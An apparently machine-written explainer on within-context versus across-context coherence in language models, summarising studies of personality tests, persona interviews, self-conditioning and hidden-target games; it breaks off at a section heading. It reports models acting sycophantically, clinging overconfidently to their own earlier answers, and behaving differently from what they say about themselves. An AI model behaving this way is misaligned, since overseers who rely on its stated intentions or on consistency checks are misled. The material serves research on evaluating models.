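# Within-context and across-context coherence in language models

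## What is the difference between coherence within a context and across contexts?

Coherence is the degree to which a model's statements fit together, in the sense that all of them could be true at once. A language model's output depends on its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training, and on the text it receives with each query. A tester can measure within-context coherence by asking related questions in a single conversation, where the model receives its earlier answers as input. To measure across-context coherence, the tester asks each question separately, so that no answer can influence another. A model may do well in the single conversation and badly in the separate queries. This matters for AI safety because some methods of supervising models treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of reliability when nobody can check the answers directly.

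### What carries over from one query to the next

The context is all the text a model receives when it produces an answer: instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and the question. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the large body of text used to train the model.

Chat software normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at each turn, though the model can seem to remember how the conversation began. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default. Both companies also offer services that store the conversation so that developers don't have to resend it, but the old text still goes into the model, and OpenAI still bills for it as input. Anthropic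 adds that developers can write the earlier turns under the model's name themselves. An experimenter can therefore insert an answer that the model never gave and see what it says next.

A fresh context is a new query that contains none of the model's earlier answers. Opening a new chat window does not guarantee one, because ChatGPT's memory feature lets future conversations "start from shared context rather than from scratch", according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The feature supplies text, which may include relevant information from past conversations (OpenAI, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*). An ordinary user comes closest to a fresh context with a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized", an option described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, though OpenAI may still make limited use of earlier context in rare safety cases.

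Conversely, chat interfaces may drop the oldest turns of a long conversation when space runs out, or replace them with a summary. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, and providers differ on whether that reasoning stays in the context. According to Anthropic's guide, which dates from the Claude 4.6 models, the software strips it out between turns, while OpenAI has a setting that keeps it for models that support this. The same conversation is therefore not always the same context, so a careful experiment specifies exactly which text the model received.

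### Sampling and temperature

Developers train a model to predict the next word from the words before it, as Anthropic describes for Claude. When the trained model answers a question, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. At a temperature setting of 0, the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. The same question in the same context can therefore get different answers.

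Some of that variation remains in practice even at temperature 0, which should remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add a long column of figures slightly changes the total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. A user who sends the same question twice may therefore get two different answers. Testers cannot use temperature 0 at all with some recent models. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, for example, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Testers can account for the variation by asking each question many times and using the frequency of each answer.

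### The two kinds of coherence

Write p(a | q) for the probability that a model gives answer a when its context holds question q. Take two related questions, q₁ and q₂. In both protocols the model answers q₁ first, so a₁ comes from p(a | q₁). The protocols differ in the second answer:

- first exchange visible: a₂ is drawn from p(a | q₂, q₁, a₁)
- fresh context: a₂ is drawn from p(a | q₂)

Within-context coherence is how well a model's statements fit together when it can see its earlier statements. Across-context coherence is how well they fit together when the model makes each one in a fresh context. Both are measured by a consistency rate, the share of related answers in a test that do not contradict each other.

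Suppose q₁ is "Is Lisbon further north than New York?" and q₂ is "Is New York further north than Lisbon?" The cities are at different latitudes, so one answer must be yes and the other no. Under the visible protocol, the tester asks q₁ and then asks q₂ in the same context, after the model's reply. Under the fresh protocol, the tester asks the questions in separate queries, so the model can't see q₁ or its reply when it answers q₂.

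A model might say yes to each question 60% of the time in a fresh context (the figures are invented for illustration). In separate queries the two answers are independent draws, so the chance of a consistent pair, one yes and one no, is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. In a single conversation the second answer can depend on the first, and if the model always makes them consistent, the consistency rate is 100%. The weights and questions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier output on what it says next in the same context.

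### Which answers should fit together

To measure coherence, a tester needs questions whose answers constrain one another. The tester can then run a consistency check, which finds answers that cannot all be right, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The literature uses a handful of relations between answers, which the two cities can illustrate.

| Relation | Questions | Answers that clash |
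|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | "Is Lisbon further north than New York?", asked twice | Yes; no |
| Paraphrase | "Is Lisbon further north than New York?" / "Does Lisbon lie at a higher latitude than New York?" | Yes; no |
| Negation | "Is Lisbon further north than New York?" / "Is it false that Lisbon is further north than New York?" | Yes; yes |
| Ordering | "Is Lisbon further north than New York?" / "Is New York further north than Madrid?" / "Is Lisbon further north than Madrid?" | Yes; yes; no |
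| Description and behaviour | "Which unit do you use for distances if nobody names one?" / "How far is Lisbon from New York?" | "Kilometres"; a figure in miles |

Any row works under either protocol. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, found that models contradicted themselves even on tasks as simple as comparing points on a line or working out relations in a family tree. The smaller models were all highly inconsistent, and even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, among the strongest models at the time, were not fully consistent.

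Some tests don't fit cleanly into either protocol. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had a model produce something with a stated property, then called the same model again to judge whether the output had that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, and must then solve the rewritten question. Although the judging happens in a separate call, that call is not a fresh context by the definition above because it contains the model's own earlier output.

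### Three kinds of disagreement

Variation between samples of one prompt is the spread within p(a | q₁). For example, a model asked the same question a hundred times may answer yes sixty times and no forty times. Variation between differently worded prompts is a difference between p(a | q₁) and p(a | q₁′), where q₁′ is a paraphrase of q₁. Answers to different questions q₁ and q₂ contradict each other when they don't satisfy the relation that links the questions.

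Variation between samples and inconsistency across contexts can occur separately. A model that always says yes to both the Lisbon and New York questions contradicts itself in every pair, even though its answers never vary between samples. If a model instead splits 60 to 40 on a question under every possible wording, its answers vary between samples, but the wording doesn't affect the split. Lowering the temperature reduces variation between samples but doesn't help a model whose most likely answers contradict each other.

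Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 families of five questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, and ran nearly all their models at temperature 0. For example, they reformulated "Is it true that cats are mammals?" as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered both the base question and its passive-voice rewording correctly in 98.7% of the families where a rewording applied. For the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the figure was 72.4%. A test made up only of light rewordings would have missed most of the problem. However, the questions come from templates, and stacked negations are rare in ordinary speech, so the gap may not be the same size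 in everyday use.

The literature uses the word "consistency" for all of this and more. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition; some authors made up their own, and others gave none. They distinguish studies that vary the input, for example by paraphrasing it, from studies that draw several outputs from one input, and they warn that a high temperature can make a model look more inconsistent than it normally is. "Self-consistency" is especially ambiguous. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) it is a score for repeated sampling, separate from the scores for paraphrasing and for "cross-contextual consistency". Mancoridis and Hitzig use it for agreement between a model's product and its later judgement of that product. The nearest earlier term for across-context coherence is the "cross-context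 consistency" that Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, measured on integer sequences.

### Coherence is not accuracy

Coherence is different from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives each its own formal condition. Implication consistency requires that a model that accepts p, and accepts that p implies q, also accept q. Factuality consistency requires that the answer follow from an external body of verified facts. A model can meet the implication condition even if all its beliefs are false.

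In the invented Lisbon example, the correct answers are no and then yes, because New York is further north. In separate queries, the model is right 40% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, an average of 50%. In one conversation, the model always makes its second answer consistent with its first, so both are right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 60%. The consistency rate rises from 48% to 100%, while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. Asking the questions in the opposite order would raise accuracy to 60%, so the change in accuracy depends only on which question comes first.

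Two answers may also agree simply because both are right. Suppose a model answers two yes/no questions, where the right answer to one fixes the right answer to the other, and gets each right with probability r, independently. The pair is coherent when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability r² + (1 − r)². For r = 0.95 that is 90.5%, even though nothing in the model ties the two answers together. A high consistency rate on easy questions is therefore mostly a by-product of accuracy. Questions that the model often gets wrong, or that have several acceptable answers, are better tests of coherence.

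Researchers often correct agreement rates for guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig subtract the agreement expected by chance, p, from the observed rate, C, and rescale the result as (C − p) / (1 − p), so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A raw rate of 75% on a yes/no test becomes 0.5. The correction removes agreement due to guessing but not agreement that comes from both answers being right.

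Some published "consistency" figures partly measure accuracy. Gu and Chen count a family of five questions as consistent only if all five answers match the correct labels, so a model that gave five matching wrong answers would fail despite being perfectly coherent. On this metric GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3%, against 98.9% accuracy on the base questions alone. With its reasoning effort set to high, the larger GPT-5.4 passed only 20% of the families about "all" and "some", mainly because it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions. A family that got this answer to all five questions would be coherent but wrong. Gu and Chen's counts for the separate question types imply that this could have happened in at most five of the 40 failed families, so the great majority were real contradictions.

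Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more coherent models are more accurate in medicine, using a collection of model errors that physicians had confirmed. Across ten models, those with higher agreement scores reproduced more of the errors, even after an adjustment for performance on a medical benchmark (p = 0.036 under the stricter of two ways of computing the uncertainty). Within a single model, however, the agreement score on a medical concept did not predict how many errors the model made on that concept. Ten models is a small sample for a claim of this kind, and the study is observational. One possible explanation, which Mancoridis and Hitzig leave to future work, is that a model that tends to say yes to whatever it is shown will approve its own output, and so score as consistent, whether or not it applies the concept in a stable way.

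## What happens when the same questions are asked in one conversation and in separate ones?

The direct way to compare within-context and across-context coherence is to ask one model the same questions in a single conversation and in separate ones. Personality questionnaires suit this because they have many short items with fixed answer options, so testers can compare the answers item by item. Most of the paired experiments from 2025 and 2026 use such questionnaires or interviews with simulated people.

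### A personality test taken both ways

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave a 120-item personality inventory to seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all from 2024 or earlier. Each item was a statement about the model, such as "You love to daydream", and the model picked one of five options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", which the experimenters scored from 1 to 5. In the isolated condition, the model answered each item in a fresh context. In the history condition, it saw all the earlier items and its answers to them before answering the next item.

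The experimenters gave each model the test three times and counted the share of items that received the same score in all three runs. A model that picked options at random would reach about 4%. They changed one thing at a time between runs: the temperature, the wording of the options ("Strongly agree" became "Completely Aligned" and then "Perfectly Compatible"), the order of the options, the instruction, or the wording of the items. They kept the temperature at 0 except when they were varying it.

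With reworded options, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical scores on 11.67% of items (14 of 120) in isolation and on 70.00% (84 of 120) when it could see its earlier answers. The table gives this result for each model, along with the average over all five kinds of change.

| Model | Reworded options, isolated | Reworded options, with history | Average of five changes, isolated | Average of five changes, with history |
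|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.67% | 70.00% | 32.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.17% | 92.50% | 58.3% | 78.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 59.17% | 75.83% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 25.00% | 34.17% | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.17% | 45.83% | 36.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.17% | 83.33% | 46.0% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 61.67% | 36.67% | 51.8% | 53.5% |

Including the conversation history raised agreement in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and change, and lowered it in eight. When questions were asked in isolation, the Llama models' average agreement rose with their number of parameters. Adding history slightly lowered the average for the smallest model, raised it most for the middle one, and raised it only slightly for the largest.

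The Llama comparison has two weaknesses. The 70B model belongs to a later release than the other two, so size is not the only difference between them. The agreement rate also counts slightly different answers as complete disagreement. On average, two runs of the 405B model differed by 0.63 points per item in isolation and 0.37 with history, so its answers moved closer together even though the share of exact matches hardly changed.

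In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) found a similar split by size in a larger set of open models. They gave the models personality questionnaires with and without conversation history and measured how much the answer to each question varied over repeated runs. With history, answers varied less in models above 50 billion parameters and much more in smaller ones. The correlation between size and the change in variability was −0.51 (p = 0.013). The group of large models is small, though, with four in the paper's parallel test of paraphrasing against nineteen smaller ones.

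Conversation history made answers less consistent in a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. When Sandhan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, history cut its agreement rate from 64.17% to 14.17%. They suggest that the model overanalyses simple items and sometimes looks for a pattern in its earlier answers, then guesses at it differently in each run. They left DeepSeek-R1 out of their main results, so their finding that history improves consistency comes only from models that answer without a long reasoning stage. Tosato and colleagues also found that reasoning generally made questionnaire answers more variable. Many newer models reason before they answer, so the gains in the table may not apply to them.

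### Agreement between runs and agreement inside a run

The agreement rate compares answers to the same item across runs, and in the history condition each run is a separate conversation. For a given item, let p₁(a), p₂(a) and p₃(a) be the chances that the model's answer gets score a in the first, second and third run. The runs are independent, so the chance that all three agree is the sum of p₁(a) × p₂(a) × p₃(a) over the five possible scores. This sum involves only one item, so the rate does not directly measure whether the answers within a conversation are consistent with each other.

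Suppose a model chooses between "accurate" and "inaccurate" at random on the first item and then repeats that choice for the remaining 119. Each conversation is uniform, but three runs will all agree only 25% of the time on average, the same rate as for a model that answered every item at random in isolation. Conversation history raises the agreement rate only if it pushes separate conversations towards the same answers, and it can lower the rate by pushing them towards different ones. This may explain why GPT-4-Turbo's agreement fell from 52.50% in isolation to 32.50% with history when the experimenters changed the instruction, though they attributed the drop to the model's heavy training to follow instructions.

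Sandhan and colleagues attribute the gains to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its context. Here the examples are its own earlier answers. The more of its recent answers GPT-3.5-Turbo could see, the closer its scores came to those of the full-history condition. In another test, they entered "neutral" as the model's answer to every earlier item, because the models normally chose that option for only two or three of the 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

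The falsified history is the study's clearest evidence of self-conditioning, because the questions stayed the same and only the answers under the model's name changed. It also shows how a model could have a high agreement rate without a stable view of itself. Three runs of Gemini-1.5-Flash with the same falsified history would agree almost perfectly, because the model would copy the answers in that history.

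Conversation history also changed the personality the test measured. The models often scored the same item differently in isolation and in conversation, and the overall profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo shifted most. Each condition produced a fairly stable profile, but the two profiles differed. An agreement rate computed separately for each condition cannot measure this disagreement across contexts.

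To find out which profile was better, the experimenters had the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters whose personalities human annotators had already rated. With conversation history, the average error against the human ratings fell slightly, from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. A second measure, a similarity score, rose from 67.92 to 68.69 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 68.62 to 68.93 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers scored 67.44 on the similarity measure, so it barely separates the role-playing models from chance, and the case for preferring the history condition is weak.

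They came closest to measuring coherence within a conversation when they checked whether models rated related statements consistently. They used 38 pairs of statements with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models did well on the similar pairs but poorly on the opposite ones, even with their earlier answers in the context. A model that rates almost any statement about itself as accurate would show this result, because agreeing with everything is consistent for similar pairs and inconsistent for opposite ones. That tendency would also produce high agreement between runs.

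### Interviewing a simulated person twice

Answers about a person's life can contradict each other more plainly than answers about personality. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed persona agents, language models set up to play a particular person, which some researchers use in place of human participants. The interviewer, also a language model, asked ten basic questions about matters such as year of birth, occupation and children, then forty follow-up questions that each built on earlier answers, and finally the first ten again. Another model judged the transcripts, and 63 real people took the same interview for comparison.

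One of the three scores based on the judge's work is internal consistency, the harmonic mean of the share of turns in which the agent gives a substantive answer and the share in which it avoids contradicting anything it said before. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so an agent can't score well by dodging questions. One group of agents contradicted itself in only about 4% of turns but gave a substantive answer in 20%, and its internal consistency score was 0.31. The judge compares each answer with everything before it, so it can catch contradictions that appear only when three or more statements are taken together. For example, one agent gave its spouse's name, then said that this person had died in 2004, and then said the wedding was in 2018.

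External consistency combines how often the agent makes claims that a web search can check with how rarely the search refutes them, so it is closer to accuracy than to coherence. Retest consistency is the share of the ten basic questions that the agent answers the same way at the end of the interview as at the start. The first answers are still in the context, so retest consistency, like internal consistency, measures within-context coherence.

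Kim and colleagues then asked the agents the basic questions again in a new session. They tested ten personas in each of eight groups. One group used the commercial service Character.ai, and two used models fine-tuned (trained further) to play characters, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM. The other five used Google's Gemini-3-Flash, which receives the persona as text.

| Group | Internal consistency | Retest, same session | Retest, new session |
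|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.90 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

As expected, the first three groups of agents repeated themselves almost perfectly when they could see their earlier answers, and changed between 16% and 21% of their basic facts in a new session, although the persona description was the same both times. The other five groups agreed with themselves more in a new session than within one. The difference is large for OpenCharacter, but for DeepPersona and Human Simulacra it is much smaller than the variation between individual personas, so it may be noise. Both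 fine-tuned models often gave irrelevant answers, and some of the weaker agents changed basic facts within a session even though they could see their earlier answers, in one case moving a birth year from 1999 to 1944.

In the same-session retest, the old answers are visible, but the model has also just answered forty probing questions, and scores tended to fall slightly as interviews got longer. A low score there may therefore reflect a model that does worse in long conversations, a problem that a reset would remove. Sampling is a less likely cause of the disagreement between sessions. When the experimenters always took the most likely token and shuffled the questions, five groups improved a little, while the two fine-tuned ones got worse (Character.ai does not allow this setting).

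Two other persona studies found that answers were steady between conversations but drifted somewhat within them. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a standard clinical questionnaire in 50 separate runs. For five of six models, the scores varied by only 2–4% on average, and 30% of item-condition combinations got the same score in all 50 runs. When the experimenters added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, the scores rose over its course for four of five models. The steady scores were also higher than those in published data on real patients.

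In *Stable Personas* (2026), the models' self-ratings moved by 0.20 points or less between the sixth and eighteenth turns. For the personas with the strongest traits, observers' ratings of the same conversations fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona, so a tester using only the self-rating questionnaire would have missed the drop.

### Stated intentions and later behaviour

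A model's behaviour can also contradict what it says about itself. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions in each of four tasks, with items such as "I intend to flip cards carefully", and then had them do the task. The tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking and tests of sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. In one condition, the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation. In the other, they ran as separate queries with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. The experimenters repeated this under 54 settings per model and measured how closely the stated attitude or intention tracked the behaviour, as a correlation from −1 to 1.

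For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the two parts ran separately. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The card game gave a weak correlation in both conditions (0.22 and 0.12). For implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both conditions (−0.59 and −0.66) and held up across contexts better than most of the positive correlations did. Models that declared a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers.

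Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate queries. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from 0.75 in a shared conversation to 0.65 across separate queries, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B, the second most coherent model in a shared conversation, dropped from 0.72 to −0.14. Tested only in a shared conversation, it would have looked nearly as coherent as Claude 4.5 Haiku.

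Either the self-descriptions or the behaviour could have changed between conditions, so Kocielnik and colleagues checked each separately. Self-descriptions of sycophancy were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two conditions, but the correlation for sycophantic behaviour was −0.02 overall. For Qwen 235B it was −0.96, so the settings in which the model was most sycophantic with the questionnaire in view were almost exactly those in which it was least sycophantic without it. Behaviour on the implicit bias test hardly depended on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.98.

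The models may have acted as they had said they would because they could see their earlier answers, but the experimenters' questions were also in the shared conversation and could have had the same effect. The questions described a policy for the model to evaluate, and Kocielnik and colleagues argue that models tend to adopt such a policy simply because they have been asked about it. Their design removes the questions and answers together, so it can't separate this effect from self-conditioning. CAPE's falsified history can separate the two because it changes only the answers.

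Kocielnik and colleagues also gave each model a persona, hoping that a fixed character would make its self-descriptions match its behaviour across queries. The personas made self-descriptions more stable between conditions in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not restore the correlation between self-description and behaviour in any model that had lost it. The researchers recommend that safety tests meant to predict a model's behaviour in use ask about the behaviour in one session and observe it in another.

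### Questions with a right answer

A personality item has no correct answer, and the persona description or the model sets a simulated person's birth year, so in both cases the model may have little to go on except the conversation. For factual questions, training may favour one answer strongly enough that the model gives it regardless of the earlier conversation. Both protocols would then show high agreement on easy facts because the answers are correct. Any effect of conversation history would probably be largest on facts where training only weakly favours one answer, since the model's first guess could determine its second answer.

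The studies above do not establish the size of that effect. The nearest evidence comes from *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), which checked questions that occurred more than once in 100 conversations with Llama-3.1-Instruct. Some of these questions produced the behaviour under study in one conversation but not in another, generally more often when the conversation stayed on one topic. However, the conversations differed in their questions as well as the model's answers, so the check has the same weakness as the sycophancy result.

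An experiment on facts would need at least three versions of each pair of related questions. In one, the model answers the second question in a fresh context. In another, it answers after seeing the first question and its own reply. In the third, the experimenter replaces that reply with its opposite. If the second answer changes to match the replacement, the model takes its answer from the conversation. If it stays the same in all three versions, the agreement comes from what the model learned in training, whether or not that is correct.

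## Why does a model agree with what it has already said?

Self-conditioning can make a model's answers agree within a conversation even when its first answer could easily have been different.

### A worked example

A tester asks when a small museum opened. The model answers 1962 (answer A) 70% of the time and 1964 (answer B) 30% of the time. The tester then asks how old the museum was in 2000, and the model always gives the age that fits the year it has just named, 38 or 36. (The museum and the figures are invented.)

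Within one conversation the contradiction rate is 0, because the second answer always follows from the first. Now the tester opens two fresh contexts and asks both questions in each, so that the model picks a year twice:

| Year in first context | Year in second context | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1962 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| 1962 | 1964 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% |
| 1964 | 1962 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% |
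| 1964 | 1964 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |

The contexts contradict each other in the middle two rows, which have a total probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. Each conversation still makes sense on its own.

If a model chooses between two answers and gives answer A with probability p, two separate contexts disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p). A 95/5 split gives 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%, and an even split gives the maximum of 50%. Within a single conversation the rate is 0 at every split, so a test confined to one conversation can't distinguish a model that almost always says 1962 from one that picks a year at random. Asking more follow-up questions doesn't help, since ten answers that all fit 1962 still depend on a single draw. Sampling more contexts does, although five contexts will all give the same year 17% of the time at 70/30 and 77% at 95/5.

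Temperature changes how often a tester sees contradictions. If the year were a single token, a temperature of T would turn the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 into values proportional to 0.7^(1/T) and 0.3^(1/T). At T = 0.5 the split becomes 84.5 to 15.5, and two contexts contradict each other 26% of the time. At T = 0 the model always outputs 1962, so the rate is 0. The weights still give 1964 a probability of 30%, but a tester can't detect this by repeating the question in the same words.

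Asking the question a second way can reveal that the model is split between two answers. Suppose the first wording gives 1962 a probability of 70% and 1964 a probability of 30%, while "In what year did the museum first admit visitors?" gives them 45% and 55%. At temperature 1, one answer to each wording will disagree 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 52% of the time. At temperature 0, the two answers will always disagree, because the most likely year differs between the wordings. A tester at temperature 0 therefore sees either perfect agreement or complete contradiction, even though the model only moderately prefers one year under each wording.

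### Showing or hiding the first answer

The museum example assumes that a visible answer settles everything after it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how strong this effect is in real models. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, for the latitude of a city and offered two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then asked for a final choice in a second prompt. The model could see its first answer in one condition, and in the other they had replaced that answer with "xx".

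The second prompt also included advice attributed to a fictional language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank, and the prompt stated an accuracy for the adviser, from 50% to 100%. The experimenters asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions in every combination of these conditions, at temperature 1, and counted how often its final answer differed from its first.

| Model and condition | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
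|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, average of all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o, blank advice | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview, average of all advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |

Blank advice gives the purest test, because the model gets no new information between its two answers. Gemma 3 12B never changed its first answer when that answer was visible, but changed it about 12% of the time when it was hidden, a rate inferred from the averages.

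Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence here is the probability the model assigned to an option, adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. With blank advice and the answer hidden, the model's final confidence was on average within 0.001 of a perfect Bayesian reasoner's. With the answer shown, it was 0.21 too high, even though a model's own earlier guess is not new evidence about a city's latitude.

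GPT-4o comes closest to the museum example. If sampling alone caused its changes, and every question had the same split, its change rate of 35.2% would correspond to a split of about 77 to 23. But the splits must vary from question to question, and some answers may have changed because the second prompt differs from the first. The experimenters also made the questions hard on purpose, moving the two options closer together until GPT-4o got about 78% right, so the result applies to questions on which the model was unsure.

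Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has this effect. The first tested whether the model simply copies its earlier answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some runs replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it was still using the question. Some models did copy CAPE's falsified answers completely, but those personality questions had no correct answer.

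The second experiment tested whether text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights. The experimenters invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible than when it was hidden (17.2% against 33.2%).

In the third experiment, the model was told that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a negligible difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model holds on to an answer only if the answer is its own. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original prompt attached no such warning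 to the model's own answer. Still, the result shows that an answer's presence in the context isn't enough to produce the effect.

A model may abandon an answer it can see when something in the context contradicts it. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option b and is told that an adviser with 70% accuracy chose a. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in b should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule requires. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37% and make it change its answer. Showing Gemma its first answer partly offset this overreaction. It made little difference for GPT-4o, which gave way to opposing advice more than 80% of the time whether or not it could see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential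 to other people's views.

### A secret that is never written down

If agreement depends on what the context contains, a model should have trouble sticking to a choice it has never stated. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* with a version of twenty questions. They gave a model a numbered list of ten candidates and told it to choose one secretly and answer a second model's yes/no questions about it. The candidates were either numbers between 0 and 99 or things with listed attributes.

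After every turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" The model replied with a digit from 0 to 9. The game then continued from the original conversation, so the model could see all its earlier yes/no answers but not its earlier replies to this question. The drift rate is the number of times the named target changed, divided by the number of turns. A separate model checked the yes/no answers in the finished games for contradictions.

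| Model | Numbers: drift rate | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Things: drift rate | Things: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 42.9% | 11.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5% | 81.0% | 37.7% | 41.5% |

GPT-4o changed its target at least once in every game, yet the judge found no contradiction in any of them. In the number game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new target after every turn, again without a visible contradiction. Sampling can't account for much of this, because the experimenters ran these models at temperature 0. (The formula in the paper defines the contradiction score the other way round, as the share of games without one, but the table marks lower scores as better and the text treats a fall as fewer violations.)

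A change of target stays hidden as long as the old and new targets both fit the answers so far. Suppose the list includes 12, 35, 47 and 58, and the model has answered yes to "Is it above 30?" and "Is it odd?", which both 35 and 47 fit. If the model would name 35 if asked after the first question but 47 if asked after the second, its target has changed, but nobody reading the game could tell. The model can fit new answers to its earlier ones because those are in the context. The target isn't in the context, and Luo and colleagues report that models kept to a target only when the context stated it.

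A model could in principle keep to an unstated target, since the opening instructions stay in its context and could lead it to the same pick at every turn, but these models did not. They may have had no target between the added questions and worked out a suitable one each time they were asked. In that case "drift" is a misleading word. Either way, an orderly series of answers gives a tester no evidence that they come from one fixed choice.

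The experiment is small. Its percentages are consistent with about 20 games per model in the number game and about 40 in the game with things, and some games share their opening turns, so they aren't independent. Reasoning raised the drift rate in the number game for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 and lowered it for Claude. But with reasoning, DeepSeek's visible contradictions fell from 81.0% to 28.6% of games.

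Luo and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One training method penalised the model for moving away from its first reply about the target. It cut the drift rate from 36.8% to 14.0%, but every game still contained a visible contradiction. Another method, which trained the model on the replies themselves, hardly reduced drift but cut the share of games with a visible contradiction from 100% to 14.3%.

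### When the model's internal state changes too

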